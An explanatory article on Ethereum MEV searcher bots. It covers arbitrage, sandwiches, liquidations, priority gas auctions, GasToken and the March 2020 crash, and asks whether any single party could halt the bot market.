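# MEV searcher bots: a machine-to-machine market that no single operator can pause

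## How searcher bots work and what halting them would mean

Searcher bots are programs that trade on public blockchains and profit from the order in which transactions run. A bot might buy a token in one place and instantly sell it for more in another, repay a stranger's failing loan and take the collateral at a discount, or buy just before someone's large order and sell just after it. The profit available from these strategies is called maximal extractable value, or MEV.

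Each bot's owner can switch it off, but nobody owns the market in which the bots compete, which is why people who think about economies of AI agents are interested in it. The traders are software, the market has run for years, and it is hard to identify anyone who could stop it. How hard depends on the chain and on what "stop" means, so this section first explains how the market works.

### Transactions, blocks and gas

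A blockchain is a record of accounts and balances that many computers keep in identical copies. Ethereum, where most of the bots' history took place, records who owns how much ether (ETH), its currency, and also stores programs called smart contracts. A smart contract has its own account and can hold money, but it runs only when called. According to *Transactions*, a page of ethereum.org's documentation, only an account with a private key can send a transaction, and contract accounts have none. So even a bot whose trading logic is stored on the chain depends on a computer off the chain to sign its instructions.

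A transaction is a signed instruction to pay an account or call a contract with specific inputs. The sender broadcasts it, and it joins the mempool, the public pool of transactions waiting for a place in a block. Anyone who runs a node can read the mempool and see the size and direction of a trade before it happens.

A transaction in the mempool takes effect only after a validator includes it in a block. Validators are machines whose operators have deposited at least 32 ETH, and every twelve seconds the protocol randomly chooses one to propose the next block. A block is an ordered list of transactions. Every node executes them in that order, each starting from the state the previous one left, as the companion page *Blocks* illustrates. Whoever assembles the block chooses the order and doesn't have to follow time of arrival. The order matters because a trade that is worth $600 in fourth place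 may be worth nothing in fifth.

Ethereum measures computation in units of gas and charges for each unit. A plain transfer of ether takes 21,000 units. For each unit, the sender pays a base fee, which the protocol sets and then destroys, and a tip, which goes to the validator. The tip is also a bid for an early place in the block. In the example in *Gas and fees*, the base fee is 10 gwei (a gwei is a billionth of an ether) and the tip is 2 gwei, so the transfer costs 21,000 × 12 = 252,000 gwei, or 0.000252 ETH. That would be about fifty cents with ether at $2,000.

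The sender owes the fee even when the transaction fails. A contract can reject a call partway through, which programmers call a revert. The protocol then undoes every change the transaction made but keeps the fee. In an example from *Blocks*, a user named Bob sends 1.2 ETH to a contract. If the contract reverts, Bob gets his 1.2 ETH back but loses 0.0035 ETH in fees, and the failed transaction stays in the block, where anyone can see it. A transaction is atomic if its steps either all succeed or are all undone, and much of the bot economy depends on this property.

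### MEV and its four main forms

The ethereum.org page *Maximal extractable value (MEV)* defines MEV as the most value anyone can extract from producing a block, beyond the standard reward and gas fees, by including, excluding or reordering transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) coined the term as "miner extractable value", because miners ordered Ethereum's transactions at the time. Validators replaced miners in September 2022, and the "m" came to stand for "maximal".

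Flashbots, an organisation that builds software for this market, defines MEV as value that someone can extract "permissionlessly", meaning without any special rights. A searcher needs no licence or exchange membership, so there is none for anyone to revoke. Flashbots also points out that MEV exists on any chain where some party is responsible for ordering transactions, which includes nearly every chain.

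In atomic arbitrage, the simplest form, a bot buys a token on one on-chain exchange and sells it at a higher price on another within a single transaction. Daian and colleagues traced a case from 15 November 2018 in which someone had offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, apparently because of a mistake in using the exchange's software. A bot's contract filled that offer and a matching sell offer in one transaction and made a profit in both currencies. The ethereum.org page links to a larger example, a transaction that turned 1,000 ETH into 1,045 ETH by trading between the exchanges Uniswap and Sushiswap.

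CEX-DEX arbitrage exploits price gaps between a centralized exchange (CEX), a company that holds its customers' assets and matches their orders, and a decentralized exchange (DEX), which is a set of smart contracts. The bot makes one half of the trade on-chain and the other half on the CEX. No single transaction can span both, so the trader needs its own capital and risks the price moving between the two halves. The model in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?* (2026) attributes the gaps mostly to sudden price jumps, and the paper concludes that shorter block times would probably not eliminate them. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025) calls this trade "the darkest part of the MEV dark forest," a somewhat fair description because outsiders see only the on-chain half, which looks like any other swap.

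*Transaction Priority & Block Building on Ethereum*, an article by Duschang for the data firm Coin Metrics, describes a sandwich that harmed a user in block 24,650,612. The user's order to swap ether for a token sat in the mempool for ten seconds. A bot placed a larger order for the same token ahead of it, which pushed the price up, so the user paid a higher price and received fewer tokens. The user's order raised the price further, and the bot then sold its tokens at that higher price.

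Sources disagree on whether sandwiches are atomic. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts them as atomic MEV because the profit is complete within one block. The ethereum.org page calls them riskier than arbitrage because they are not atomic. Both are right by their own definitions, but a sandwich takes two separate transactions, as *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s* (2025) notes, and the all-or-nothing guarantee covers only one transaction at a time. A bot can therefore complete the purchase and be left holding the tokens.

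Liquidations are the remaining form. Lending contracts let people borrow against collateral up to a set fraction of its value. If the collateral's value falls too far, the contract lets anyone repay part of the loan and take collateral worth somewhat more. Bots compete to do this first. Lenders depend on them because no employee of the lending protocol calls in bad loans, and the crash of March 2020 showed what happens when bots fail to liquidate them.

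### One arbitrage, worked through

Most on-chain exchanges that bots trade against are automated market makers. An automated market maker is a contract that holds reserves of two tokens and trades with anyone at a price it computes from those reserves, without keeping a list of buyers and sellers. In the classic formula, x·y = k, x and y are the two reserves, and a trade must leave their product, k, unchanged. Someone who takes ether out must put in enough of the other token to restore k, and the next ether costs more.

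In a simple example without trading fees, two such pools hold ether (ETH) and USDC, a token worth about a dollar. Pool A holds 1,000 ETH and 2,000,000 USDC, so the price of ether there is $2,000. Pool B holds 1,000 ETH and 2,100,000 USDC, so the price there is $2,100. A bot buys some amount d of ether from A and sells it to B.

After the purchase pool A holds 1,000 − d ether, and the formula fixes the cost at 2,000,000 · d / (1,000 − d). Selling to B brings in 2,100,000 · d / (1,000 + d). Each extra bit of ether is worth trading as long as B still pays more for it than A charges, so the profit peaks where the two prices meet:

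2,000,000,000 / (1,000 − d)² = 2,100,000,000 / (1,000 + d)²

Taking square roots gives (1,000 + d) / (1,000 − d) = √1.05 ≈ 1.0247, so d ≈ 12.2 ETH. The bot pays A about $24,695, collects about $25,305 from B, and keeps about $610.

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Before: ETH | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Before: USDC | 2,000,000 | 2,100,000 |
| Before: price of 1 ETH | $2,000 | $2,100 |
| After: ETH | 987.8 | 1,012.2 |
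| After: USDC | 2,024,695 | 2,074,695 |
| After: price of 1 ETH | about $2,050 | about $2,050 |

Trading 12.2 ETH earns the bot half of the $1,220 that the initial gap of $100 per ether would imply, because its own trading pushes A's price up and B's price down. Larger trades earn less, and at about 24.4 ETH the profit is back to zero.

Suppose a second bot found the same gap and its transaction lands just behind the first. The prices have already met, so buying another 12.2 ETH from A to sell to B would lose about $610. On an ordinary pair of exchanges, traders often complete one half of a trade and then find the other half gone. But the second bot trades through its own contract, and its owner has written the last line to revert the transaction unless the contract ends up with more USDC than it started with. The condition fails, both trades are undone, and the bot loses only the fee. Assuming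 the attempt used 200,000 units of gas at the 12 gwei of the earlier example, the failure cost 0.0024 ETH, or about $5.

So the second bot risks $5 for a chance at $610, a ratio that explains much of the later history of these bots. The risk grows if the bot offers a large tip to get to the front, because the tip is part of the fee and the bot pays it on whatever gas it used, win or lose. To avoid this, the contract can pay for its position by transferring money as one of its own steps, so that a revert undoes the payment along with everything else.

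### From spotting the gap to getting paid

A bot usually notices the $100 gap before it exists, while the large purchase that will leave pool B in the state described above is still pending. *The Bidding Games* (2025) describes the parts of a professional system for catching such gaps on Polygon, another blockchain. A detector filters pending transactions as they arrive and simulates what each would do to the pools. An execution engine turns the most promising route into a transaction designed to run directly after the pending purchase, and attaches a bid. A contract on the chain carries out the swaps and, if they succeed, pays the bid. The off-chain parts are written in languages such as Rust or C++ for speed, and the system's operators later go through old auctions to see what their competitors did.

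The profit is in the bot's contract as soon as the transaction ends, with no further step needed to collect it. However, according to ethereum.org, searchers in the most contested trades may pay 90% or more of their revenue for the right to be first. In the example above, 90% would be $549 of the $610.

Some bots, called generalized frontrunners, don't search for opportunities themselves. They copy any pending transaction that looks profitable, very often one from another bot, and replace the address that receives the money with their own. They then run the altered transaction on a private copy of the chain to check that it makes money, and submit it with a higher fee.

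On chains where gas is cheap, a bot can skip the simulation and tolerate constant failures, because each failure costs only a fee of a fraction of a cent. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) distinguishes targeted search, in which a bot simulates first and then sends one transaction for one opportunity, from probabilistic search, in which it sends a stream of transactions that check the pools as they execute and trade only if they find an opportunity. The paper measures both on Base, a fast chain built on top of Ethereum, between June 2025 and February 2026. Probabilistic bots accounted for 23% of the arbitrage activity, 95% of the spam (attempts that paid their fee and achieved nothing), and a fifth of the chain's gas use.

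### Searcher, builder, relay, proposer

On Ethereum today, validators seldom assemble the blocks they propose. The searcher finds an opportunity and packs its transactions, often together with the user's transaction they depend on, into a bundle, an ordered set that it sends privately to a builder. The builder combines bundles from many searchers with ordinary transactions to make the most valuable block it can, then bids to have that block used. The relay checks that builders' blocks are valid and passes the best bid to the proposer, the validator whose turn it is. The proposer signs the winning block without having seen its contents and takes the payment, and the builder keeps whatever is left over. MEV-Boost, the software that connects them, accounted for over 92.5% of all blocks as of December 2025, according to Zhang and colleagues. A few builders win most of the auctions. Ethereum's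 developers intend to move this division of labour into the protocol with an upgrade named Glamsterdam, but in late November The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reported that they had set a date only for a test network.

### Four things that "halt" can mean

People who argue about whether anyone can stop the bots tend to mean different things by it.

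An owner can easily stop one bot by shutting down the machine that signs its transactions, which leaves its contract idle on the chain. This changes very little, because the price gap between pool A and pool B is still there. The next bot in line takes the $610, probably paying less to get it because it has one fewer competitor.

The programmers of an exchange or a lending protocol can include a function that lets an administrator pause the contract, after which calls to it revert. If they leave it out, nobody can pause the contract. If pool A had such a function and an administrator used it, the arbitrage above would become impossible, but so would every ordinary user's trade in pool A, and bots would carry on in all the other pools. Pausing a lending contract during a crash can do harm, because it may delay liquidations while the collateral keeps losing value.

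An intermediary can refuse to process the bots' transactions. Builders, relays and proposers are few enough to name, and each handles the traffic of many bots at once. One obstacle is lost revenue. A builder that leaves out our arbitrage gives up the $549 that came with it, and to win the auction it must still outbid every builder that included the trade. It must do the same for the next block, twelve seconds later. A proposer that refuses also gives up money, and its refusal lasts for only one block because each validator proposes only occasionally, as *Block proposal* explains.

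Suppose that the refusing parties control a random half of all blocks. A transaction that can wait has a 1 in 32 chance of still being left out after five blocks, which is one minute. This delay would matter little for an ordinary payment, but it would matter for a bot, because its opportunity rarely lasts a minute. The trade would still happen, because if the refusal hits only that bot, a rival takes the trade, and if it hits all bots equally, the price gap mostly stays open until a willing builder produces a block.

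The intermediary would also need a way to recognise bots. Atomic arbitrage is easy to identify because the trades visibly start and end with the same asset, but the on-chain half of a CEX-DEX trade looks like an ordinary purchase of ether. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to identify such trades with about 92% accuracy, but it relied in part on statistics about how each contract had been used, and a newly deployed contract has no such history. A builder that refused everything suspicious would turn away many ordinary customers.

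Refusal can still matter. The calculation assumed that half the blocks stayed open, and the result would be quite different if 95% were closed, or if nearly everything passed through one company's software. A chokepoint is a party or component whose refusal or failure would stop or filter many bots at once. Whether Ethereum has any chokepoints has changed over the years. Its developers are worried enough about them to have planned a feature, due in the upgrade after Glamsterdam, that would make it harder for builders to exclude valid transactions. In November 2026, some developers were arguing for dropping the feature to make room for other work.

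Finally, a whole chain can stop, which halts the bots along with everyone else. No single validator can stop Ethereum, because when a proposer is offline, its slot stays empty and the next proposer carries on. Many newer chains built on top of Ethereum instead have a sequencer, a single operator (often a company) that orders all transactions. If the sequencer stops, everything that depends on it stops too.

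The claim to test is that no single party can stop all the bots while the chain keeps running. The broader claim that nobody can stop the bots is false. A single party is one person, company or key-holder acting alone, so a coalition of builders, or a majority of validators agreeing to change the rules, would not refute the claim. Neither would an owner who shuts down a bot or an administrator who pauses a contract, because neither stops all the bots. Halting the whole chain doesn't count either, because ordinary users must still be able to send their transactions. The claim would be refuted if one party could filter out the bots and go on serving everybody else. On Ethereum, the candidates are the large builders and the relays. On a chain with a single sequencer, the obvious candidate is the company that runs it, since that company already decides what goes into every block.

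## 2017–2019: bots outbid each other in public

In 2017 Ethereum miners assembled blocks themselves, without builders or relays. They normally put the transactions with the highest gas price first, and they kept the whole fee. To get ahead of a rival, a bot had to offer a higher gas price in the mempool, where the rival could see the offer and top it. Daian and colleagues named these contests priority gas auctions.

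### A day on EtherDelta

The early bots traded mostly on EtherDelta, an exchange that kept its list of orders on an ordinary server but left the matching to its users. A trader signed an order, such as an offer to sell 100 tokens for 1 ETH, and posted it to the list. Anyone who wanted the deal sent the signed order and a counterorder to the exchange's smart contract, which carried out the swap. If one trader offered to sell a token for 1 ETH and another offered to buy it for 2 ETH, both orders stayed on the list until someone filled both and kept the difference.

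*The Cost of Decentralization in 0x and EtherDelta*, a 2017 blog post on Hacking Distributed, counted 45 opportunities for profit in 24 hours that August, worth 14.7 ETH (about $4,470) in total. More than half of that value came from traders who had obviously mistyped a price. The researchers, who later wrote *Flash Boys 2.0*, then built a simple bot and sent 12 orders. Seven succeeded, and the other five failed because someone else took the order first or its owner cancelled it in time. The researchers left most of the opportunities alone because trading on all of them would have required about 80 ETH worth of tokens, which they didn't have.

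An average opening was worth 0.32 ETH and a failed attempt cost 0.004 ETH in gas, so they put a bot's expected daily profit at

45 × (0.583 × 0.32 − 0.417 × 0.004) ≈ 8.3 ETH,

or about $2,500. That is an extrapolation from twelve orders on one day, and it holds only if no competitors turn up. They did turn up, and soon outcompeted the researchers' own bot. Most of the profitable bots that the team tracked later had joined shortly after the post, which, in its authors' words, "inadvertently sparked a thriving cottage bot economy". They may be taking too much of the blame. The post appeared in the middle of a boom in token sales, and a flood of new tokens and inexperienced traders would probably have attracted bots anyway.

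### Nine months of bids

A blockchain keeps only the bids that end up in a block, and the network discards the rest within seconds. To record whole auctions, Daian and colleagues ran six modified Ethereum nodes in different data centres, each connected to about 256 others, and logged every sighting of a transaction from a suspected bot. Over nine months they collected 708 million sightings, typically hundreds for each bid.

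"Flash Boys 2.0" estimated the bots' earnings from blockchain data. It counted only what it called pure revenue, meaning single transactions that made several trades and came out ahead in every asset involved. It found 138,948 of these, which earned at least $6 million in total. The true total was certainly higher, because the search covered only some exchanges and left out every strategy that could lose money on a trade.

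The median winner kept 65% of the revenue after paying for gas, but this overstates profits because it leaves out the cost of servers and failed attempts. Most opportunities also had only one bidder. Where bots did compete, many winners made roughly nothing, but the average winner still kept most of the revenue. That is surprising because bots could raise their bids several times a second, and the paper's theory is mainly an attempt to explain it.

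### Thirteen seconds in November 2018

The paper's main example is the mistaken Free Coin order of 15 November 2018. Two bots competed to fill it and the matching sell order, a trade that brought in about 0.79 ETH, or $267 at the time.

Bots could bid dozens of times for the same trade because every Ethereum transaction carries a serial number, called a nonce. The chain accepts only one transaction per account and nonce, so a bot pays for at most one of its bids. To raise its bid, the bot sends the trade again with the same nonce and a higher gas price, and miners replace the old version with the new one.

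One bot sent 42 bids and the other 43. These are the first two and last two from each, with the two that the miner included:

| Seconds elapsed | Winning bot (gwei) | Losing bot (gwei) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 | 25.10 | |
| 1.593 | | 25.00 |
| 1.624 | | 28.75 |
| 1.679 | 28.81 | |
| 4.949 | 134.02 (mined) | |
| 5.599 | | 133.76 (mined) |
| 13.383 | 5,834.77 | |
| 13.416 | 7,716.48 | |
| 13.462 | | 7,701.08 |
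| 13.759 | | 8,856.24 |

The losing bot seems to have raised its bid by 15% each time. Forty-two such raises from 25 gwei give 8,856.24 gwei, exactly its last bid. After its opening bid, the winning bot bid about 0.2% more than its rival at each step. In the block, its lead was 0.26 gwei per unit of gas, or about one cent in total.

The winner's transaction used 113,265 gas at 134.02 gwei, so it cost 0.01518 ETH (about $5) and left a profit of roughly 0.77 ETH. The loser's transaction went into the same block, but the orders were no longer available by then. Its contract stopped after using 33,547 gas, and its owner paid about $1.50 in fees and earned nothing.

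### Why the bidding went on

Both mined bids date from around the fifth second, but the bots kept bidding for another eight seconds. A miner took a snapshot of the mempool, arranged the best-paying transactions into a draft block, and then searched for the solution to a computational puzzle based on that draft. Later bids had no effect until the miner made a new draft. MiningPoolHub, the pool of miners that produced this block, had apparently drafted it around the fifth second and was still working on that draft when it found the solution.

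The bots could not detect this. Another miner with a newer draft might have found the next block first, and then the later bids would have counted. Because its draft was stale, MiningPoolHub collected about 0.02 ETH from the two bots. At their final bids, with the same gas use, it would have collected about 1.26 ETH. Auctions like this one gave miners a good reason to refresh their drafts more often.

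The final bids still look too high. At 113,265 gas, a bid of about 6,975 gwei would use up the entire 0.79 ETH, and both bots bid more than that. This may not be a bug, because the loser also has to pay. Suppose a bot is losing with a bid of 7,701 gwei. If it stops there, its failed transaction will cost 0.258 ETH. If it raises to 8,856 gwei and wins, it pays 1.003 ETH for 0.79 ETH, a loss of 0.213 ETH. Raising therefore loses less than stopping, provided that the rival doesn't raise again. After another 15% raise, winning would have lost more than giving up.

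### A game in which the loser pays

Economists call a contest like this a dollar auction, after a thought experiment in which people bid for a dollar bill and the losing bidder also pays. Daian and colleagues adapted it to Ethereum in a model where two bots, the usual number in the auctions they recorded, compete for a $1 prize. The loser pays only part of its last bid, as in the Free Coin auction, where the failed transaction used about 30% as much gas as the successful one.

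Either bot can bid at any time, except that it must wait a short interval between its own bids, and it sees the other's bids only after a delay. Each new bid must exceed the bot's own previous bid by a minimum percentage, which was 12.5% by default in Parity, the most common node software. A bot can beat its rival's bid by any amount, however small.

The auction ends when the next block appears, which happens at random, after 15 seconds on average. The time already elapsed does not help predict how much is left.

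The bots' profits depend heavily on the random ending. If blocks arrived on a fixed schedule, both bots would wait until the last instant and bid once, without time to see the other's offer. That amounts to a sealed-bid auction, in which each would offer nearly the whole dollar and keep almost nothing. The paper predicted that sealed bids would become normal once Ethereum replaced mining with scheduled blocks, but they became normal while Ethereum still used mining.

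One strategy in the data was blind raising, in which a bot raises its bid on a fixed schedule and ignores its rival. Reacting to the rival should work better unless the reacting bot sees bids too late. If its delay is longer than the blind bot's interval between bids, each answer arrives after the next bid is already out, and it never catches up. Bots therefore needed to be fast at both seeing and sending bids. The auctions got faster over the period. Most early ones had ten raises or fewer per bot, and later ones had considerably more.

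### Taking turns

Every raise moves money from the bots to the miner, so both bots would do better with fewer and smaller raises. The paper describes a strategy that achieves this, in which the bots take turns at fixed intervals and each raises by the minimum. The strategy is enforced by a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. If one bot bids early or raises too much, the other immediately bids the full value of the prize plus the loss it would take if outbid, which leaves no profit for either bot.

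The bot that is ahead when a block arrives wins, so two bots that take turns in the lead have roughly even chances. At the speeds that Daian and colleagues measured, a bot that bids out of turn would lead for only about 0.1 seconds before the other bot retaliated. The chance of a block arriving in that time is 1 − e^(−0.1/15), or about 0.7%. If no block arrives, the bot has ruined the auction and still owes the loser's fee. If it waits for its turn, it leads for a full 0.4 seconds, with a 2.6% chance of a block, and then gets more turns.

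Neither bot can improve on this pattern by changing its strategy alone, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The owners don't need to talk to each other or even know who the other is, since each bot can see from the bids whether its rival is keeping to the pattern. The equilibrium depends on fast reactions. In one of the paper's examples, with turns of two seconds and a reaction time of three, cheating becomes profitable at some point in the auction. A bot that expects its rival to cheat next turn does better to cheat now, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, so cooperation fails throughout the auction.

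Over time, the bots' typical raises settled at two levels, 12.5% and 15%. Daian and colleagues see this as movement towards cooperation, though they don't claim that the bots played the exact equilibrium in their model. Perfectly cooperating bots would have had no reason to bid against each other in public. Some owners may have privately agreed not to do so, which from outside would look like the many opportunities with a single bidder.

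The evidence for cooperation is weaker than the paper suggests. A selfish bot trying to beat its rival as cheaply as possible will also raise by the minimum when it can, and the paper's formula for a reacting bot includes this behavior. It would be stronger evidence if bots punished a rival that cheated, for example by jumping to the full value of the prize, but the paper gives no count of such cases. High profits don't prove cooperation either. The Free Coin winner kept 98% of its revenue because the miner's draft was already fixed when the price rose sharply.

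### What the auctions cost everyone else

The losing bot's failed transaction took up limited block space, so ordinary users had to pay slightly more for the rest. The discarded bids took up no block space, but thousands of nodes had to receive and relay them. On chains where gas is cheap, bots later gave up much of this bidding and sent masses of attempts instead.

*A2MM* (Zhou, Qin and Gervais, 2021) measured how far the strain that bots put on Ethereum's network had grown two years later. It found that 88.8% of the arbitrage transactions that bots placed right behind a user's trade came with a flood of network traffic. Congestion slows the spread of new blocks, so miners more often waste effort on blocks that the chain then discards, which makes the chain easier to attack.

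Their remedy was an exchange contract that does the arbitrage inside the user's own transaction, leaving much less for the bots. When they replayed past trades on two exchanges, the design would have freed about a third of the block space that exchange transactions had used. That saving depends on traders moving to the new contract, which nobody could force them to do.

### Paying miners to rewrite history

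Daian and colleagues worried more that the same profits might tempt miners to replace blocks that had already been mined. Miners normally extend the latest block to earn the block reward, which was 3 ETH at the time. In early 2019 an error in an exchange's pricing formula let a bot make 101.6 ETH from a single trade, in a block whose ordinary fees came to 0.022 ETH. Another miner could have earned far more by replacing that block with its own version and taking the trade for itself than by mining the next one.

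In an undercutting attack, a miner replaces a recent block full of valuable transactions and leaves some of the value unclaimed to give other miners a reason to build on its version. Researchers had described this as a problem Bitcoin would face around 2140, when its block reward runs out. Daian and colleagues argued that Ethereum already had the problem. In 12,002 of the blocks they studied, arbitrage revenue was larger than all the ordinary fees. Zhou and colleagues cite a calculation that even a small miner would profit from replacing a block when the MEV in it exceeds four times the block reward. The 101.6 ETH trade was worth almost 34 times the reward.

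"Flash Boys 2.0" introduced the time-bandit attack, in which someone with most of the network's computing power rewrites hours of the chain, already knowing how prices moved. In the paper's example, a token rises from $1 to $3, and $1 million of it changes hands over 24 hours. An attacker who rewrites that day and takes the buyer's side of every trade gains $2 million. Renting enough computing power for a day would have cost about $1.78 million in March 2019, leaving a profit of around $220,000.

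This calculation generously assumes that the attacker could rent that much equipment and resell all the tokens at $3, although selling so many would push the price down. The paper reports no such attack. It also didn't find miners favoring particular bots, since the bots' transactions were spread evenly across the mining pools. Daian and colleagues suggest that miners may have feared being caught. The argument does show that the reward for honest mining was no longer far larger than the reward for cheating, and that the difference depended on what people happened to trade on the chain.

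### GasToken

Breidenbach, Daian and Tramèr changed the market by publishing *GasToken*, code that let bots store gas when it was cheap and use it when it was expensive. Two of the three also co-wrote *Flash Boys 2.0*, a study of these bots.

GasToken exploited Ethereum's gas refunds. Ethereum charged gas for storing data and gave some back to anyone who later deleted it. OpenZeppelin (2021), a smart contract security firm, explains that this refund could cover up to half the gas of a transaction. A bot could therefore store meaningless data when gas prices were low and delete it during an auction. One participant in the discussion of *EIP 3298*, a proposal to abolish the refunds, put the cost of making a token at 20,000 gas and the saving from using it at 10,000. At those figures, using a token saved money once the gas price had more than doubled, and during an auction the price could rise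 a hundredfold.

Miners ranked transactions by gas price without first calculating refunds. A bot with 0.02 ETH to spend on a 200,000-gas transaction could normally offer 100 gwei. If using GasToken got half the gas refunded, the bot could offer 200 gwei for the same money and go ahead of a rival that was paying more in total. By 2019, according to Daian and colleagues, no bot could compete seriously without GasToken. Once every serious bot used it, it gave none of them much advantage over the others, and the network was left storing the junk data.

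In November 2018, The Next Web (2018) reported that attackers could make some exchanges pay for minting GasToken, because those exchanges covered withdrawal gas without a limit. The Block's *Security experts release disclosure for an Ethereum vulnerability* lists IC3, the research institute that two of GasToken's authors belonged to, among those who disclosed the problem.

Ethereum's developers ended the use of gas tokens by changing the refund rules. Buterin and Swende (2021), in *EIP-3529*, proposed cutting the main storage refund from 15,000 gas to 4,800 and limiting refunds to a fifth of a transaction's gas. They named arbitrage bots as frequent users of gas tokens and advised the bots' owners to rewrite their code because the tokens would become worthless. The change took effect with an upgrade on 5 August 2021 (1inch, *Ethereum’s London hard fork will make some tokens useless*). It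 came more than three years after GasToken's release, required changing the rules for every Ethereum user, and took away one of the bots' tools without stopping the bots.

### Who could have stopped an auction

Anyone who wanted to stop the Free Coin auction had about five seconds. The trader who had made the mistake could try to cancel the order, but as Hacking Distributed had warned the year before, a cancellation was itself a transaction and had to get into a block ahead of the bots. Outbidding them at the five-second mark would have cost only a few dollars, but the trader would have had to notice the mistake in time and then raise the bid as fast as two programs. If the exchange's contract had had a pause function, its administrator would have faced the same race, because a pause is also a transaction.

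The exchange's operator could take the orders off its list, but the bots already had signed copies, which the contract would still accept. The 2017 post described a design that avoids this by requiring the operator's signature on every trade as well. The operator can then refuse an order as soon as its owner cancels it, so there is no race. But the operator can also keep the best trades for itself, as the operator of a centralized exchange can.

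A bot's owner could withdraw a bid by replacing it with a cheap transaction that did nothing, but that would have let the rival take the trade. After an auction, only the owner could give the money back. Some traders who had lost money to a bot wrote to it on a public comment page, and one asked, "any chance you can find it in your heart to send it back?"

MiningPoolHub could have left both bots out of its block at a cost of about 0.02 ETH, which was less than 1% of the block reward and much less than refusing costs a builder today. But no pool could keep the bots out of another pool's blocks, and nobody knew in advance which pool would find the next block. If MiningPoolHub had refused the two orders, the next miner could still have included them about fifteen seconds later.

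## 2020: liquidation bots and the crash of 12 March

Lending contracts became one of Ethereum's main uses between 2018 and 2020. They rely on bots to close failing loans, whereas Ethereum would have worked well without the arbitrage bots of 2018. On 12 March 2020 the price of ether collapsed, and two of the four operators whose bots served the lending protocol MakerDAO dropped out for hours. Bots that kept running bought millions of dollars' worth of collateral for almost nothing.

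### A loan that needs a bot

A lender on a blockchain usually doesn't know who its borrowers are and can't take them to court, so it asks for collateral worth more than the loan. A smart contract holds the collateral and gets its current value from an oracle, a service that reports outside prices to contracts. When that value falls too far, nothing happens until somebody calls the contract, as the *Tax Policy Handbook for Crypto Assets* (2024) notes of MakerDAO. Borrowers can rescue their loans by adding collateral or repaying early, but Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2021) point out in *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* that this is impractical for most people, who can't watch prices and fees around the clock.

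Lending protocols pay strangers to carry out liquidations. According to *A theory of Lending Protocols in DeFi* (2025), researchers class these liquidations as a benign form of MEV, provided that the bot doesn't exploit other people's pending transactions. Anyone may take part, but few do. *Systemic fragility in decentralized markets* (Lehar and Parlour, 2022) examined 42,324 liquidations on Aave and Compound, two large lending protocols, between September 2018 and May 2022. It found 1,007 liquidator addresses, and the top 20 took 75% of the collateral. One operator can own several addresses, so the real concentration may be higher.

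A loan's health factor determines whether a bot may step in:

health factor = collateral value × liquidation threshold ÷ debt

The protocol sets the threshold for each kind of collateral. Once the health factor drops below 1, anyone may liquidate the loan. Suppose someone deposits 100 ETH at $2,000 each and borrows $150,000, with a threshold of 0.80. The health factor is 200,000 × 0.80 / 150,000 = 1.067. If ether falls to $1,850, the collateral is worth $185,000 and the health factor is 0.987.

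Most protocols limit how much of the debt a bot can repay at once. Qin and colleagues reported a limit of half on both Aave and Compound. So a bot repays $75,000 and, with a 5% bonus, takes collateral worth $78,750, or about 42.6 ETH. The borrower still has $106,250 of collateral against $75,000 of debt, which brings the health factor back up to 1.13.

The bot doesn't need to own $75,000. It can take a flash loan, and if it doesn't repay the loan within the same transaction, the whole transaction reverts. Lehar and Parlour describe a bot that repaid $39,330 of someone's debt on 12 May 2022 and received 22.80 ETH. It sold 21.50 ETH to recover what it had spent, paid the miner 0.85 ETH, and kept 0.45 ETH, or about $879. It liquidated 42 other loans that day.

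### How one liquidation causes another

The bot in the $1,850 example would probably sell its 42.6 ETH immediately. Suppose it sells to pool A from the worked arbitrage, after trading has brought that pool's price down to $1,850. By the formula x·y = k, the bot gets about $75,650 for the ether and pushes the price down to about $1,707. It keeps only $650 of its $3,750 bonus. With a slightly smaller pool, the liquidation would lose money and the bot wouldn't attempt it, which is another reason a loan can go unliquidated.

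If the oracle picks up the new price, other borrowers' loans that were safe at $1,850 may now be open to liquidation. In a liquidation cascade, bots sell that collateral too, and the price falls again.

A branching ratio, n, describes how strongly a cascade feeds itself. It is the value of further liquidations that each dollar of liquidation causes. If selling $1 million of collateral lowers the price by 0.5%, and a 0.5% fall exposes another $600,000 of collateral to liquidation, then n = 0.6. A first round of $10 million leads to $6 million more, then $3.6 million, and so on. The total is

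first round ÷ (1 − n) = 10 / 0.4 = $25 million,

or 2.5 times the first round. With n = 0.9 it would be ten times, and at n = 1 the cascade would continue until it ran out of loans.

The ratio rises when exchanges have little money in their pools or when many loans have similar trigger prices. *Liquidations* (Perez, Werner and colleagues, 2020) found that a price change of only 3% could expose more than $10 million on Compound to liquidation. Qin and colleagues estimated that, in April 2021, a 43% fall in the price of ether would have exposed up to $1.07 billion on MakerDAO to liquidation.

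The formula is useful for thinking about cascades but has forecast them poorly. In a single-author preprint, *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) tested it on seven crashes in crypto futures and found that it predicted neither their timing nor their severity. During the crash of October 2025, the ratio on one futures exchange was only about 0.1 to 0.2, so the 0.6 above is only illustrative. That measurement excludes feedback through other exchanges, and the exchange's own reserve absorbed most of the forced sales.

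Lehar and Parlour measured how liquidations of on-chain loans move prices. On 23 February 2021 a bot sold 12,841 ETH for bitcoin on the exchange SushiSwap to close one loan, and ether's price there fell by 8.1%. Arbitrage bots bought some of the cheap ether, but over roughly the next hundred blocks the price was still 2.4% lower than before the sale. Across their sample, about 39% of the price movement remained five blocks later. *Mitigating Decentralized Finance Liquidations with Reversible Call Options* (2023) similarly reports that the sale of collateral from one Compound loan cut the collateral's price on Uniswap by 6.95%.

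Lehar and Parlour estimate an average price fall of 18.7% for waves of at least 100 liquidations. They get this figure by applying x·y = k to a single sale of the same total size. This assumes that nobody buys between liquidations, so the figure is probably an upper limit. They also found more large price moves in five-minute intervals with liquidations than in the intervals just before and after. This suggests that the liquidations helped cause the moves, though a sudden price fall would also cause liquidations within the same five minutes.

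After an isolated liquidation, arbitrage bots pushed the price back, leaving no measurable lasting effect. When liquidations came in waves, the bots only partly restored the price. Halting every bot during a crash would therefore also halt the arbitrage bots that were buying.

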